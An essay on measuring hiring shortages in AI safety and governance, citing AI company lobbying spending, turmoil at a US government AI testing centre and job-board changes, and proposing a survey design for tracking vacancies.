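AI companies are spending much more on lobbying in the United States. Anthropic's spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Both then set quarterly records between July and September, according to UA.News's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Anthropic spent $2.1 million that quarter, about 19% more than its average for the previous two quarters, and OpenAI spent $1.5 million, about 35% more than its own average.

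Lobbying also covers more subjects than it used to. One lobbyist quoted by PYMNTS compared AI to an export-controlled technology, an infrastructure project, a defence purchase and a liability question all at once. That suggests demand for policy staff from several backgrounds. But spending figures don't show how many people a company has hired, since it can spend the money on outside firms, and most of this lobbying serves commercial interests. A nonprofit that wants stricter rules may need more staff to respond to this lobbying but have no more money to hire them.

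By contrast, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that staff have left CAISSI, the US government's own testing centre, and that it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government fired one director within days of appointing him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. An employer who told MATS in 2025 that applicants should get experience inside government might now be more careful about which part of government to recommend.

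Some of the older findings have probably held up better than others. People still learn how a legislature works mainly by working in or near one, and US federal agencies still mostly hire citizens. Findings about which employers are recruiting, how many people they want and what they can pay are much more likely to be out of date.

Counting job advertisements again will help only to a limited extent, because the 80,000 Hours job board has changed what it lists. In July 2026 it stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change (*Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). If a board lists 100 AI jobs and 100 others and then drops half of the others, AI's share rises from 50% to 67% even with no new AI jobs. The staff may also find more AI jobs once they have fewer others to check. Zurek hopes to repeat the count in 2027 and will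 have to allow for both effects.

### A better study

Official surveys such as the UK's Employer Skills Survey are a good model because they separate hard-to-fill vacancies from ordinary ones and record employers' reasons for the difficulty. AI safety has so few employers that a study could try to reach nearly all of them.

It would start with a list of employers. McAleese's organisations and the 540 that have appeared on the 80,000 Hours board are a good beginning, but both lists favour groups the field already knows. The US lobbying register would add others. In 2025 it recorded 774 organisations that lobbied on AI, according to an OpenSecrets analysis in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Most of them are ordinary businesses, such as defence contractors and insurers, so someone would have to pick out those that work on AI safety. Publishing the list would let readers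 point out what was missing.

The researchers would then divide the list by type of employer and country, and sample each group separately. There are few enough governance groups to invite them all. Suppose there are 100 and 50 take part. If the 50 are typical of the rest, the margin of error on a percentage is about ten points, compared with 14 points for 50 employers out of a very large population. To check this, the team could phone some of the non-responders, ask just two of the questions, and compare their answers with those of the 50.

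At large companies and in governments, the study should survey the head of each team, because the head of a lab, for example, may not know how many people applied for a job on the policy team. It should also publish results both per employer and per vacancy, so that one large employer doesn't dominate the average.

Questions about each post that an employer tried to fill in the past year would be more useful than questions about hiring needs in general.

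| Record for each post | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Main duties, chosen from a fixed list | Whether "research" means work on AI systems or on policy |
| Whether the employer had the money and permission to hire | Whether the vacancy was real |
| Whether the employer advertised the post | How much job boards miss |
| Dates of opening, offer and first day of work | Whether the delay came from finding someone or from paperwork |
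| Number of applicants, and number who met requirements written in advance | How scarce qualified people were |
| Offers refused, and why | Whether pay or location was the problem |
| Who got the job, and whether they were still there a year later | Whether the employer's requirements were sensible |

Two recent cases from the US government show why the second and fourth rows matter. The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026) describes an official audit of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the other seven during a reorganisation, so a qualified applicant would have made no difference to what looks like a severe shortage.

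About 250 prospective hires at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, were waiting for clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). CISA had already found these people, but a researcher who asked only how long posts stayed empty would mistake the delay for a lack of applicants. A training programme started in response might make the queue for clearance longer.

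The same person may apply to ten employers, so adding up each employer's qualified applicants could count that person ten times. The study could ask a sample of applicants where else they had applied. Employers would also have to write down their requirements before reading applications, so that they don't define "qualified" to fit the applicants they liked.

The team should ask the same employers the same questions every six months or so, and add new organisations as they appear. This would also make it possible to test predictions, as John Teichman of MATS has suggested doing with his own after two years. If employers state how many policy and technical staff they expect to hire, the team can compare that with the number they hired in the next round. Governance groups may regularly plan for five people and find the money for two, in which case anyone using their forecasts could correct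 for it.

One reader of the generalist study suggested adding up what organisations spend on each kind of role, which could reveal more than asking about their problems. Spending would be a good addition to the survey. If an organisation calls policy staff its top priority but spends 5% of its salary budget on them, it may have failed to recruit them, or it may not want them very much.

Ideally, an organization with no training places to fill, such as a university or a survey company, would run the study. Funders would agree in advance that it would publish the questions, the response rate and the number of answers from each type of employer. It couldn't release everything, because the field is so small that readers could easily identify individual employers, such as a think tank that had failed to find a director.

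Interviews would still be useful alongside the survey. If the survey found, for example, that advocacy groups took twice as long as think tanks to fill their posts, a dozen interviews with each type of organization could help explain why.
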